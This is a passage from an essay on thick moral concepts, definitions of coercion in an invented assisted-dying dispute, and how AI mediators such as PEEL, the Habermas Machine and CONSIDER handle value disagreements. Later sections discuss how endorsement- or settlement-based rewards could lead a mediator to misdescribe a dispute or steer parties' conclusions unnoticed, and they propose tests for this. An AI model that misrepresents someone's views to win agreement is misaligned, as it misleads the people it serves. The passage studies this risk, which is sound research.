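R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought we could split a thick term into a description and an evaluation, and Simon Blackburn later took a similar view. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* sets out the general form of the analysis. On this analysis, "This is cruel" would mean that the act has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them.

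In a classroom story that Hare used, one boy spat in another's face, and the other hit him. The teacher called this rude, and the boy who hit back told his opponent, with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare took this to show that a person can accept that an act fits the description "rude" without condemning it. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), Hilary Putnam suggests that the boy may instead have thought that rudeness is bad but that his opponent deserved it. That would explain why it is worth saying that rudeness is sometimes right, while nobody bothers to say that going to a restaurant is sometimes right. Putnam's reading is at least as natural as Hare's, so the story is weak evidence that the description can be separated from the condemnation.

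Blackburn had a better reason for wanting to split thick terms, which is that we need to be able to criticise them. Men who call grown women "cute", he wrote, are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, we have to separate the appearance from the admiration and say that the appearance does not deserve it. Ben might object to "undignified" in the same way, agreeing that a patient needs help to eat but denying that this is shameful. Philosophers who think that thick terms cannot be split can reply that "cute" does imply some general description, which is enough for the critic's objection, but that this description does not cover everything the word describes.

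John McDowell's argument against separating description from evaluation rests on how people apply a word to new cases. Suppose an outsider joins a community that praises people as chaste, but cannot even imagine holding the view of sex behind the praise. If "chaste" were a description with approval added, the outsider could learn the description alone and predict whom the community would call chaste next. McDowell thought this was impossible. Williams agreed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, and held that even an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word. McDowell concluded that no description free of evaluation covers the same cases as the word. A language model that predicted the community's usage would not obviously refute him, because it would have learned from people who did have the evaluative point of view, and it might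 not provide a description that an outsider could use.

But the argument does not show that such terms lack separate parts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka sketched analyses in which a term has separate parts but an outsider still could not work out how to apply it. In their account of courage, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Someone who does not know which goods the community ranks above a broken leg cannot tell which of its risk-takers are courageous. The analysis contains only description and the thin concept "good", yet the evaluation helps to determine which acts the word covers. So McDowell could be right that no value-free description picks out those acts, and Hare and Blackburn could still be right that the word has parts.

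Putnam makes a similar case about cruelty. Hare had suggested that instead of calling an act cruel, we could say that it caused deep suffering and add that there was nothing wrong with it. Putnam replies that causing deep suffering is not the same as being cruel. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they were not normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person so that the talent comes to nothing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concludes that fact and value are entangled. Even a historian who calls an emperor cruel only to describe him needs an evaluative point of view to know which of the emperor's acts count as cruel.

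Putnam's examples refute Hare's description, but a defender of Hare could try a better one, such as "causing serious harm without a good enough reason". "Serious" and "good enough" are evaluations, so Putnam is right that values keep reappearing in the description. They are also very general evaluations, of the kind that Elstein and Hurka's analysis allows. One can reject the distinction between fact and value without accepting Putnam's argument. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction but doubts that thick concepts refute it.

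Pekka Väyrynen questions the assumption, shared by most writers on both sides, that the evaluation is part of what a thick word means. On his view, someone who calls a show lewd asserts that it is sexually explicit and takes for granted that such displays are bad. Listeners pick up this judgement because people commonly use the word that way. His evidence is that people who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If "Isolde is chaste" asserted that her restraint was good, they should have no trouble denying it. People can also call her chaste while leaving open whether that is a good thing.

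Some evaluations are harder to withdraw. It sounds very odd to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but in no way bad for being cruel. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*, tested whether people can withdraw the evaluation as they can withdraw a hint. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" hints at a refusal, for example, but can add that they will come anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the evaluation did not behave like a hint, and that people could drop it more easily from words of praise than from words of blame. This does not refute Väyrynen, who thinks that the evaluation works differently from a hint, but any account that treats "kind" and "cruel" alike has to explain this difference between praise and blame.

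### Measuring an undignified death

Suppose Anna says that her mother's last weeks were undignified. A mediator looking for something measurable might replace this with how many days a dying patient has uncontrolled pain or cannot wash without help. Hospices can record both. Anna and Ben could then discuss how often people die like this and whether better care would prevent it.

If Hare and Blackburn are right, a mediator can reframe a moral dispute as an empirical one without losing anything, as long as it restates the value beside the fact. It could say, "Your mother could not wash herself for three weeks, and you think that nobody should have to live like that." Ben can then agree that she could not wash herself and still dispute the value judgment. A mediator that mentions only the washing leaves out the value, but could add it back in one sentence.

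If McDowell and Putnam are right, the mediator has changed the subject. Plenty of people need help with washing for decades and would resent anyone who called their lives undignified. Anna's mother, on the other hand, may have been clean and free of pain while the staff talked over her head as if she were not there. The new measure would include people Anna never had in mind and leave out the one person she did. Adding "and that is bad" does not help, because the description is wrong. (Whether changing the subject in this way is manipulative is a further question.)

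On Elstein and Hurka's approach, "undignified" might mean roughly that something about how a person has to live, or how others treat them, is bad, without specifying what. The word then has a factual part and an evaluative part, but the mediator cannot tell from the word alone what to measure. It would have to ask Anna what was so bad about those weeks, which means discussing her values in order to find the fact.

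On Väyrynen's view, the mediator has some reason to drop the word "undignified". Ben believes that needing help takes nothing away from a person's dignity. If the mediator asks him whether the bill would prevent undignified deaths, either a yes or a no seems to concede Anna's view of dependence, just as either answer about Isolde seems to concede that chastity is admirable. He can answer a question about pain or washing without seeming to concede Anna's view. But her judgement was in the background of her remark, so dropping the word also removes the judgement from the conversation, although nobody has disputed it.

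### How many deaths are "pressured"?

The question about safeguards also contains a thick term, "pressure". Anna expects 0.5% of assisted deaths to happen under pressure, and Ben expects 5%. Before anyone can measure the rate, they must decide what counts as pressure. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of coercion, and they disagree about whether coercion should be defined in terms of right and wrong.

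*Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by Kiener, calls accounts of coercion "moralised" if they include moral judgements. One example is Alan Wertheimer's theory (1987), in which a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim has a moral right to give in to it. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" therefore coerces, and one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Non-moralised accounts do without such judgements. Joel Feinberg, for example, looked at how harmful a person considers the alternatives to be and how much psychological pressure they experience. Defenders of these accounts say that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone just as a robber would, although the officer is doing nothing wrong.

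In an example from Robert Nozick, the choice of baseline determines whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because it would leave the slave better off, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him in the first place.

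Suppose investigators review 1,000 assisted deaths and learn everything that people said and felt. The cases and the two rules for counting them are invented. The wrongful-threat rule, loosely based on Wertheimer, counts a death if the patient applied because of a wrongful threat and had a moral right to give in to it. The felt-pressure rule, loosely based on Feinberg, counts a death if the patient applied because of strong psychological pressure from other people, whether or not anyone did wrong.

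| What happened | Number of deaths | Wrongful-threat count | Felt-pressure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative threatened violence unless the patient applied | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An exhausted son or daughter said, truthfully, that they could not go on providing care at home, and the patient dreaded a care home | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Relatives asked for nothing but sighed over the care-home fees, and the patient could not bear to go on costing them money | 25 | 0 | 25 |
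| Nobody put the patient under strong pressure | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 50 (5%) |

Anna and Ben are equally good forecasters. They could agree about what happened in all 1,000 cases and still give figures that differ by a factor of ten, because they mean different things by "pressured". If they share a threshold of 2%, both should support the law if they count wrongful threats and oppose it if they count felt pressure. They could not determine which count to use by investigating the cases further.

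The difficulty remains under the wrongful-threat rule. The table assumes that adult children are entitled to stop caring for a parent at home. Someone who thinks children owe a dying parent this care could regard the announcement as a wrongful threat, which would raise the count to 25 deaths, or 2.5%. That is above Anna's threshold, so she might have to change her mind about the bill because of a view about family duty. There is also the condition that the victim must have a right to give in. Read strictly, it would lead a person who believes that choosing to die is wrong, whatever the threat, to count no coerced deaths, so some of the firmest opponents of assisted dying would arrive at the lowest count.

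The felt-pressure rule makes the counting simpler but only postpones the moral question. As Kiener notes, defenders of non-moralised accounts often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion makes a person's consent invalid. Anna could accept the figure of 5% and reply that people also take jobs and sell houses because they feel guilty about money, and we still consider those choices their own. (In a similar debate about kidney donation, some writers think strong family expectations can coerce a person into giving a kidney to a relative.) She might then want a higher threshold for guilt than for threats. This would look like the shifting threshold that Rovelo and colleagues suspected in their study of immigration, but Anna would have a good excuse if she had been thinking only of threats when she chose 2%.

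The best definition may also depend on its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. A prosecutor who wants to imprison someone for pressuring a patient has to show that this person did wrong. A panel deciding whether a request is the patient's own may need to consider sighs as well as threats. Anna and Ben are judging the law as a whole, and they can't work out which deaths should count against it from either the prosecutor's purpose or the panel's.

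### Arguing about values by arguing about words

C. L. Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, saw that arguments that seem to be about a word are often moral ones. Anna and Ben might have such an argument about whether the sighing cases were "really" pressure. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) he described how speakers try to change what a word describes while keeping its emotional force. Nearly everyone favours dignity, for instance. If Anna says that true dignity is control over one's own life, and Ben accepts this, his approval of dignity starts to count in favour of the bill. Ben can use the same method against the bill by defining true dignity as a worth that no illness can take away.

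Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give a broader account that does not rely on Stevenson's theory of emotive meaning. In what they call a metalinguistic negotiation, people use the same word in different ways, and each recommends their own way just by using it. Suppose two cooks taste the same chilli, and one says it is spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but they are negotiating how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. This matters because a cook who has called the chilli spicy can hardly add more spice.

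Their example of torture has higher stakes. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once used a narrower definition, which required the pain inflicted to be on the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant body function. Someone using the UN definition can truly say that waterboarding is torture, and someone using the old Justice Department definition can truly say that it isn't. They still disagree, because they want different definitions to govern how a state treats its prisoners.

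Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right. Anna and Ben could give up the word "pressured", talk only about threats and sighs, and still disagree about whether sighs are a reason to reject the bill. Two librarians could also negotiate over what counts as a pamphlet without any moral disagreement. But as long as Anna and Ben keep using the word "pressured", they can argue about what families may ask of the dying without ever mentioning that question.

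They may not notice that they are doing this. Plunkett and Sundell think it unreasonable to expect ordinary speakers to know whether they are disagreeing about one shared concept or promoting two rival ones. A mediator could therefore end the negotiation without anyone noticing. The double crux procedure tells people to define their terms, so a mediator that helps them do it appears to be doing clerical work. Suppose it says, "To be clear, let's call a death pressured if somebody threatened the patient." Anna and Ben agree. The investigators then report a rate of 0.5%, which is below the pair's shared threshold of 2%, so both support the bill. If the mediator had proposed including everyone who felt strong pressure, the same evidence would have led both to oppose it. They don't discuss whether a family's sighs matter morally in either conversation, but they settle that question when they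 accept the definition.

The mediator may not have intended any of this. Threats are more likely than sighs to leave messages or witnesses, so a mediator that prefers measurable terms will tend to choose the narrower definition. Definitions can also decide much larger disputes in advance. *Are Markets Coercive?* criticises the libertarian position that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, arguing that it makes the definition of coercion depend on a moral judgement.

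A moral disagreement could go unnoticed even with the open offer, because the disagreement about what counts as pressure would come up in the discussion of safeguards, which all three of them consider factual. The mediator could make it explicit by giving both counts and asking Anna and Ben which deaths worry them.

### Some questions are more factual than others

If Putnam is right, no sharp line separates facts from values anywhere, even in physics. Scientists rely on values when they prefer a simple or coherent theory to a clumsy one. But Putnam also says that these values differ from ethical ones, and Anna and Ben can agree about what makes a survey reliable without agreeing about the bill. Putnam rejects an absolute dichotomy between facts and values, but a difference of degree is enough for a mediator to work with.

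*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that even if no definition of coercion is free of values, some depend on fewer or less contentious moral assumptions than others. The same is true of the questions a mediator might ask. Anna and Ben's moral views will hardly affect their answer to "How many applicants did the panels turn down?" The answer to "How many patients said they felt like a burden?" depends on how the survey worded the question, but they can both check the wording. To answer "How many were pressured?" they have to decide whether the sighs count as pressure, and to answer "How many died with dignity?" they would first need to have most of the moral argument.

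McDowell's question about new cases suggests a way to test how factual a term is for two particular people. The mediator could describe ten invented patients and ask Anna and Ben, separately, which of them acted under pressure. If their answers match, "pressured" is probably factual enough for this conversation, whatever philosophers decide about its meaning, though Anna and Ben might still disagree about an eleventh patient. If Ben says the woman whose family sighed acted under pressure and Anna says she did not, evidence about how well the panels work will not resolve their disagreement.

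Argument might still settle a dispute that facts can't. Putnam's main complaint about the fact/value dichotomy is that people use it as a "discussion-stopper". They say "that's a value judgement" and feel excused from thinking further. A mediator that skips the values on the grounds that only factual questions have answers makes the same mistake. Ben could ask Anna whether she would still see no pressure if the family had sighed every day for a year, or if they had known exactly what effect it was having. She might find it harder than she expected to say why a threat counts as pressure but the sighing doesn't.

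## What do existing AI mediators do with disagreements about values?

An AI mediator has to notice that Anna and Ben disagree about whether a family's sighing counts as pressure before it can ask Anna about it. Several research groups have built systems that could help, but most have worked on only one part of the job. Some systems identify what people disagree about, while others try to calm people down or bring them closer together.

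### Finding the source of a disagreement

The most detailed method of diagnosis is PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), which Koçak and colleagues built for their study of podcast debates about AI. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. PEEL analyses transcripts and never talks to the speakers, so it is not a mediator. But a mediator would have to do something similar before it could tell Anna and Ben what their dispute was about.

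Two language models do each task independently. A third compares their answers with the source text and makes the final decision. The analysis has four steps.

1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI, then break the summary into conclusions and the premises that support them. They label each premise as a definition, a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, or an evaluation. If Ben were a guest, "5% of assisted deaths will happen under pressure" would be a forecast, "training helps doctors to notice coercion" a causal claim, and "a doctor should never help to end a life" an evaluation.
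2. They add the premises that the speaker left unstated. They assume that the speaker meant to argue coherently, and supply whatever the argument needs. Someone who says that AI will destroy jobs and concludes that governments must act is also assuming that the loss of those jobs would be bad. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument had at least one unstated premise.
3. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic and consider whether one person could hold both. If not, they look for the particular premises that conflict, which the researchers call divergences.
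4. They separate root divergences from derivative ones. A derivative divergence would disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement first, and a root divergence would not.

The fourth step could save a mediator a lot of time. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system forever, disagreed on seven points, but only three were root disagreements. One was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other disagreements depended on that, including whether built-in rules of obedience would be reliable. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of danger and countermeasure applies when there is no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable,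 so a mediator would have found no disagreement about that.

The researchers then compared how often speakers disagreed about each type of premise with how often they used it. In the table, the first figure is the type's share of root divergences, and the figure in brackets is the share expected if speakers disagreed about every type in proportion to its use. The table leaves out definitions, and the value figure for AI companionship is a share of all divergences.

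| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present or past facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
| AI companionship | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Factual disagreements in the broad sense, which include disagreements about causes, forecasts and present or past facts, make up about 85% of the roots in the debate about extinction, 93% in the debate about jobs and 60% in the debate about companionship. A mediator that began with a factual question would therefore usually have begun in the right place in the first two debates. Values came up more in the companionship debate, but that debate was small, and the excess over the expected share was not statistically significant. Many of its participants were also talking past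 each other. Only 25.7% of the opposing pairs held incompatible conclusions, compared with 82.0% in the extinction debate.

The most common kind of disagreement in a debate is a poor guide to what any two participants disagree about. Causal disagreements were the most common in the companionship debate, but Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman accepted the same measured reductions in loneliness, and neither of their two root disagreements was factual. They disagreed about whether talking to an AI can be as valuable as talking to a person, and whether its emotional benefits justify using it as a substitute. One of the conflicting values was unstated, so the models had to supply it. Both speakers might have welcomed a mediator's proposal for a better study of loneliness, but it would have given neither a reason to change position.

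### Values that nobody states

Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of those about present or past facts, so a system that read only what people said would undercount disagreements about values. The undercount would be worse than those figures suggest, because a disagreement is visible in a transcript only if both sides state their premise. If speakers omit premises at these rates, independently of each other, both premises would be stated in about 83% of disagreements over present or past facts (0.909 × 0.909) but only 33% of disagreements over values (0.575 × 0.575). A dispute that was half about such facts and half about values would then look about 71% factual. This estimate is rough, because people are probably more likely to state a value when they know the other side rejects it. The gap is also smaller for causal claims, a third of which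 went unstated.

Koçak and colleagues expect the objection that silence about values may look like agreement, and they give two replies. The first is that PEEL's models supply unstated premises, which can then count as divergences, as they did for Kuyda and Huberman.

This helps, but the models supply only what an argument needs to be coherent, which may be a value everybody shares. Suppose Ben says that Parliament should reject the bill because patients will feel pushed into dying. To complete this argument, a model only has to add that pushing people into dying is bad, and Anna agrees with that. Ben also believes that doctors must never help to end a life, but his argument doesn't depend on that belief. If he didn't mention it, the analysis would show that he and Anna share a value and disagree about a forecast, which is what the mediator tells them in the false summary. The researchers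 acknowledge that the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinion.

Their second reply is that the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk reached the same conclusion by a different method. Its participants argued with each other for about two months, long enough for unstated values to emerge, and their disagreement still seemed to be about forecasts and causes. This is fair support for the result on extinction. But the participants were discussing how probable a catastrophe was, so they had little reason to bring up values, and the project did not cover jobs or companionship.

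Two doctoral students checked part of the method by hand. They learned the five premise types, extracted the arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries, and then reviewed what the models had extracted from them. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In the June 2026 output, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. However, language models had written the summaries, so the students could not have noticed a value that a summary had dropped. They also did not check the later steps, in which the models decide whether two premises conflict, whether the conflict is about facts or values, and whether it is a root. For those steps, the researchers report how often the models agreed with one another, but agreement does not show that the models were right. The percentages in the table depend on these later steps.

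### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, writes statements for a group to endorse and doesn't attempt this kind of diagnosis. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Although they built it on Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old, later work on AI mediation still refers to the system constantly.

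The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top statements. The participants rank these themselves and critique the winner, and the system drafts, ranks and selects again. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

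An invented example shows which statements this process favors. Anna, Ben and three others are discussing assisted dying, and they vote on three statements drafted by the system.

- A: "The bill should pass, with strong safeguards."
- B: "Any law must protect vulnerable people from pressure."
- C: "We all want to protect vulnerable people, but we disagree about whether a doctor may ever help someone to die."

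Anna and another supporter of the bill would rank the statements A, B, C. A third supporter would rank them B, A, C. Ben and the other opponent would rank them C, B, A. Statement B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, always chooses a statement that beats every other one head to head, so B wins. Only one person ranks it first, and it leaves out the objection that Ben cares about most.

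The process does not favour B for being about safeguards. If one more person had preferred an open account of the disagreement, C would have won. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their differences fairly. The critiques also let Ben write that the statement has left out his view of doctors, which he cannot do in the silent selection. This part of the design seems to work. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

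In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Deliberating with the machine also raised agreement within groups by about eight points on average, measured as the percentage on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person changing sides to join the majority raises this figure by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

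These results concern positions, such as being for or against a lower voting age. They do not show whether the people who moved had changed their minds about a fact or a value, or had grown more comfortable with the majority's view. The developers trained the system to maximise endorsement, not to look for a factual crux.

The developers also set aside the question of whether participants' opinions were accurate. The machine does no fact-checking, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. A representative sample of 200 people from the UK used it in a virtual citizens' assembly without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. In 2026, some of the developers wrote that an AI might answer participants' questions from material that organisers had checked for balance, help each person test their assumptions before the group met, or help participants add context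 to one another's factual claims. They warned that such help could also steer people towards a predetermined conclusion or silence a minority. A reliable source on how often safeguards fail would certainly help Anna and Ben. But adding one to a system that rewards endorsement would make factual reframing easier, because it would give the system new material about safeguards but not about doctors.

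### A tool for clarifying values

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, use the term "goal problem" for the question of what an AI mediator should try to achieve. They have in mind disputes such as abortion, in which people's positions are part of their identity and coherent moral outlooks support opposite conclusions. For some earlier chatbots, success meant that people moved towards the middle of an opinion scale. But the scale cannot show whether a person who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration has reconsidered, is tired, or is deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative.

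The prototype CONSIDER aims to help people understand their values and does not try to bring them to agreement. It follows John Stuart Mill's argument that even a mistaken opponent is useful, because people who never meet serious opposition hold their beliefs out of habit. The user talks to a series of AI agents in five stages.

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, which values or reasons lie behind the belief, and how strongly they hold it. It then writes a summary, which the user can confirm or amend.
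3. A second agent writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments that the opponent would not give up.
4. A third agent argues from that profile. Its instructions tell it to work out where the disagreement lies and to distinguish disputes about whether one thing causes another from conflicts over which moral commitment should come first.
5. Other models analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and which moral considerations came up.

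The separate profile is a precaution against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. An agent that improvised its opposition might drift towards the user's way of putting things.

If the agent wrote that Ben opposed the bill only because the safeguards might fail, he could correct that summary in the second stage, before the argument began, provided he read it. An omission would be harder to spot. If the summary described his worry about pressure accurately and at length but didn't mention doctors, it would contain nothing false, and he might confirm it. But the agent also has to ask Ben what values are behind his belief, so it is less likely to leave out his objection than a mediator that asks only about safeguards.

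CONSIDER has the opposite weakness on factual questions. It cannot look anything up, so it cannot check a claim about how safeguards have worked elsewhere, and its designers told it to explore the evidence users bring up without necessarily disputing it. If Ben's view depended mainly on how often the panels fail, he might spend an hour clarifying his values when a reliable figure would have helped him more. CONSIDER also does not mediate between two people, so Ben would be arguing with an invented opponent whose reasons for supporting assisted dying might not be Anna's. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that language models may produce a narrow range of such opponents. They also list the risk of belief offloading, in which users let the system form their moral beliefs for them. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but when the paper appeared nobody had evaluated whether it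 clarifies people's values or makes them more entrenched.

### Refunds, apologies and conduct policies

Researchers who study AI in live disputes have mostly chosen ones that people can settle with a deal. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, uses a dispute between a buyer who ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey but received a generic one and a seller who says the listing never promised a Kobe Bryant jersey. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies. The dispute is factual from the start, since they disagree about what the listing said.

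In the first of two studies, a version of GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes message by message and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.51 for disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 for the rest. Of 106 people who each compared one of the model's proposed interventions with one by an untrained human, 71 preferred the model's. In the second study, humans mediated 98 live disputes. The half of the mediators who stepped in closest to when a model would have had an impasse rate of 11%, compared with 29% for the other half. No language model took part in these conversations, so the difference may only mean that sensible mediators respond to the same warning signs as a sensible model.

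Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, then had a language model mediate the conversation. Human participants played the seller, and another model played the buyer. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than untrained human mediators did, and it suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it helped the parties find deals better for both was weaker.

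The "value" in the paper's title is a number of points. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, and the researchers scored a deal by how many of those points it secured. Walking away scored zero, so any deal scored at least as well as no deal. That is reasonable for a dispute over a jersey, but it would misrepresent Ben, who thinks that some laws on assisted dying are worse than no law, however much he gets in return.

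Even the jersey dispute had a moral side. In one sample conversation, a human mediator suggests a refund if the buyer returns the item. The seller agrees but still feels wronged, and complains that the buyer posted dishonest reviews and now wants compensation. The buyer will apologize only if the seller admits a mistake. The seller then refuses to negotiate further, and the buyer walks away.

This makes the success in calming people down harder to interpret. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, and quote two scholars of mediation who describe emotion as the way to discover which values a conflict threatens. If Ben becomes angry whenever the conversation turns to doctors, the mediator can learn something about his values from his anger. A mediator that calmed him by going back to the safeguards would do well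 on a measure of negative emotion but might never find out why he was angry.

The Double Crux Bot was a more direct attempt to automate the search for a crux. According to *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, it ran on a GPT model in Slack and Discord and led two users through the double crux procedure. In the announcement's example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct. One thinks a code would backfire if nobody enforced it, and the other thinks it would improve the culture even without enforcement. Their crux may be whether such codes need enforcement. The bot was meant to help them find that question and leave them to work out a solution.

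The bot's makers said it was less useful for conflicts of interest and for "personal ethics and values", so they did not claim that every dispute has a factual crux. But users had to recognise which kind of dispute they were having, and that can be hard. One suggested use was a disagreement about whether to recycle, which might concern what happens to the waste or whether people have a duty to recycle at all. A reader objected that the code of conduct example also seemed to be about values. One of the makers replied that both colleagues wanted a better workplace and differed only about how to get it. That is true of the imagined colleagues, but real ones would have to find out whether it was true of them. The makers stopped hosting the bot in May 2025, though the code is still available.

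### What the systems are rewarded for

Language models learn from whatever their developers reward or select. Researchers also tend to keep designs that score well, so a measure of success can shape a mediator even if nobody trains on it directly.

*CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing mediation of value conflicts. In it, language models play people from different countries who clash over a cultural value, and another model mediates. In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The mediator uses a "shared-values reframe", which directs them both to their wish for a positive living environment. This differs from factual reframing, but it can also pass over the disagreement, because Ryan and Mia may both want a positive living environment and still disagree about what neighbours owe each other.

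Another language model judges success on a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference. At the first stage people do not notice the difference, at the second they see it as a threat, at the third, called minimisation, they explain it away by appeal to supposedly universal similarities, and at the fourth they accept the other culture's way as equally valid. Minimisation counts as a failure, so a mediator cannot succeed just by persuading people that they agree. But the scale is a poor fit for Anna and Ben, because Ben can understand why Anna supports the bill without thinking her view as valid as his own, and he would score lower for that. The researchers also kept a mediator's message as training data only if it moved the simulated listener further up the scale than a message written without their guidance. A model trained on these examples therefore learns from messages that changed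 someone's stance, whatever the reason for the change.

*ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark based on 972 cases in a Chinese legal setting, also scores mediators by how far they shift the users' states. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had language models write calming messages for hostile arguments on Reddit. Language models drew up principles for judging the messages in each argument, people checked the principles, and another model scored the messages. The researchers also simulated the users' replies and measured signs of hostility such as toxic words and exclamation marks. They concluded that mediation reduced these signs but had little effect on how argumentative the replies were.

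The table applies these measures to the false summary.

| System | What counts as success | How the false summary might score |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Participants endorse the group's statement | Well, unless Ben objects in his critique |
| Mediator in the jersey disputes | The parties reach a deal that secures what each wanted most, with less anger | Well, if Ben settles |
| Mediators in cross-cultural conflicts | The listener comes to accept the other side's way as valid | Well, if Ben's replies sound more accepting |
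| Mediators in Reddit arguments | The message follows the principles for that argument, and hostility falls | Well on hostility; on the principles, only if none requires accuracy |
| CONSIDER | The user understands both sides' values better | Badly, if Ben checks the summary of his view |

A mediator can score well on the first three measures by misdescribing a dispute, as long as the parties like the description. This problem also affects human mediators. Hale and Gratch paid theirs a bonus of up to $3 only if the parties reached a deal, and a professional who advertises a high settlement rate has a similar incentive. A human mediator under this pressure may still feel bound to report Ben's view correctly, but developers who want a model to do so have to include that requirement in its instructions, training or tests.

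### Do language models favour factual questions?

None of this shows that language models steer moral disputes towards facts, and no published test appears to have measured whether they do. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared human and AI facilitators and found some online comments on which the models largely agreed with one another but every human disagreed with them. However, it classified responses only as positive reinforcement, negative reinforcement or neither, so it does not show whether a facilitator tends to focus on facts. In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) argues that language models could alert people when they are reasoning from different frameworks, but this proposal leaves open what models do without instructions to look for such differences.

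The tendency is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has measured. People state their facts more often than their values, so a model that relies on the conversation has more factual material to use. Asking a factual question is also a good way to calm a dispute, and most of these systems get credit for doing that. But the mediator in the Ryan and Mia example turned to a shared value, and the Habermas Machine can select a statement that openly describes a moral disagreement. A language model may be as likely to hide a value disagreement behind a vague common value as behind a question about evidence.

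Researchers could use the threshold test to find out. They could give a model the same opening conversation many times and change only Ben's reason for opposing the bill. In one version he would support the law if pressure affected no more than 2% of assisted deaths, and in another he would oppose it even if pressure affected none. If the model asked about safeguards equally often in both versions, its questions wouldn't reflect a difference that matters. Human mediators would need to do the same task, since starting with the safeguards may be good practice in either case. It would also help to give Anna the fixed principle in some versions, in case the model treats principled support for the bill differently from principled opposition. Counting questions would not be enough, because the mediator could ask the same first question after an open offer as in the silent selection. The researchers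 would also have to check whether the mediator ever told Ben and Anna that the safeguards were only part of their dispute.

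## When does influence count as manipulation?

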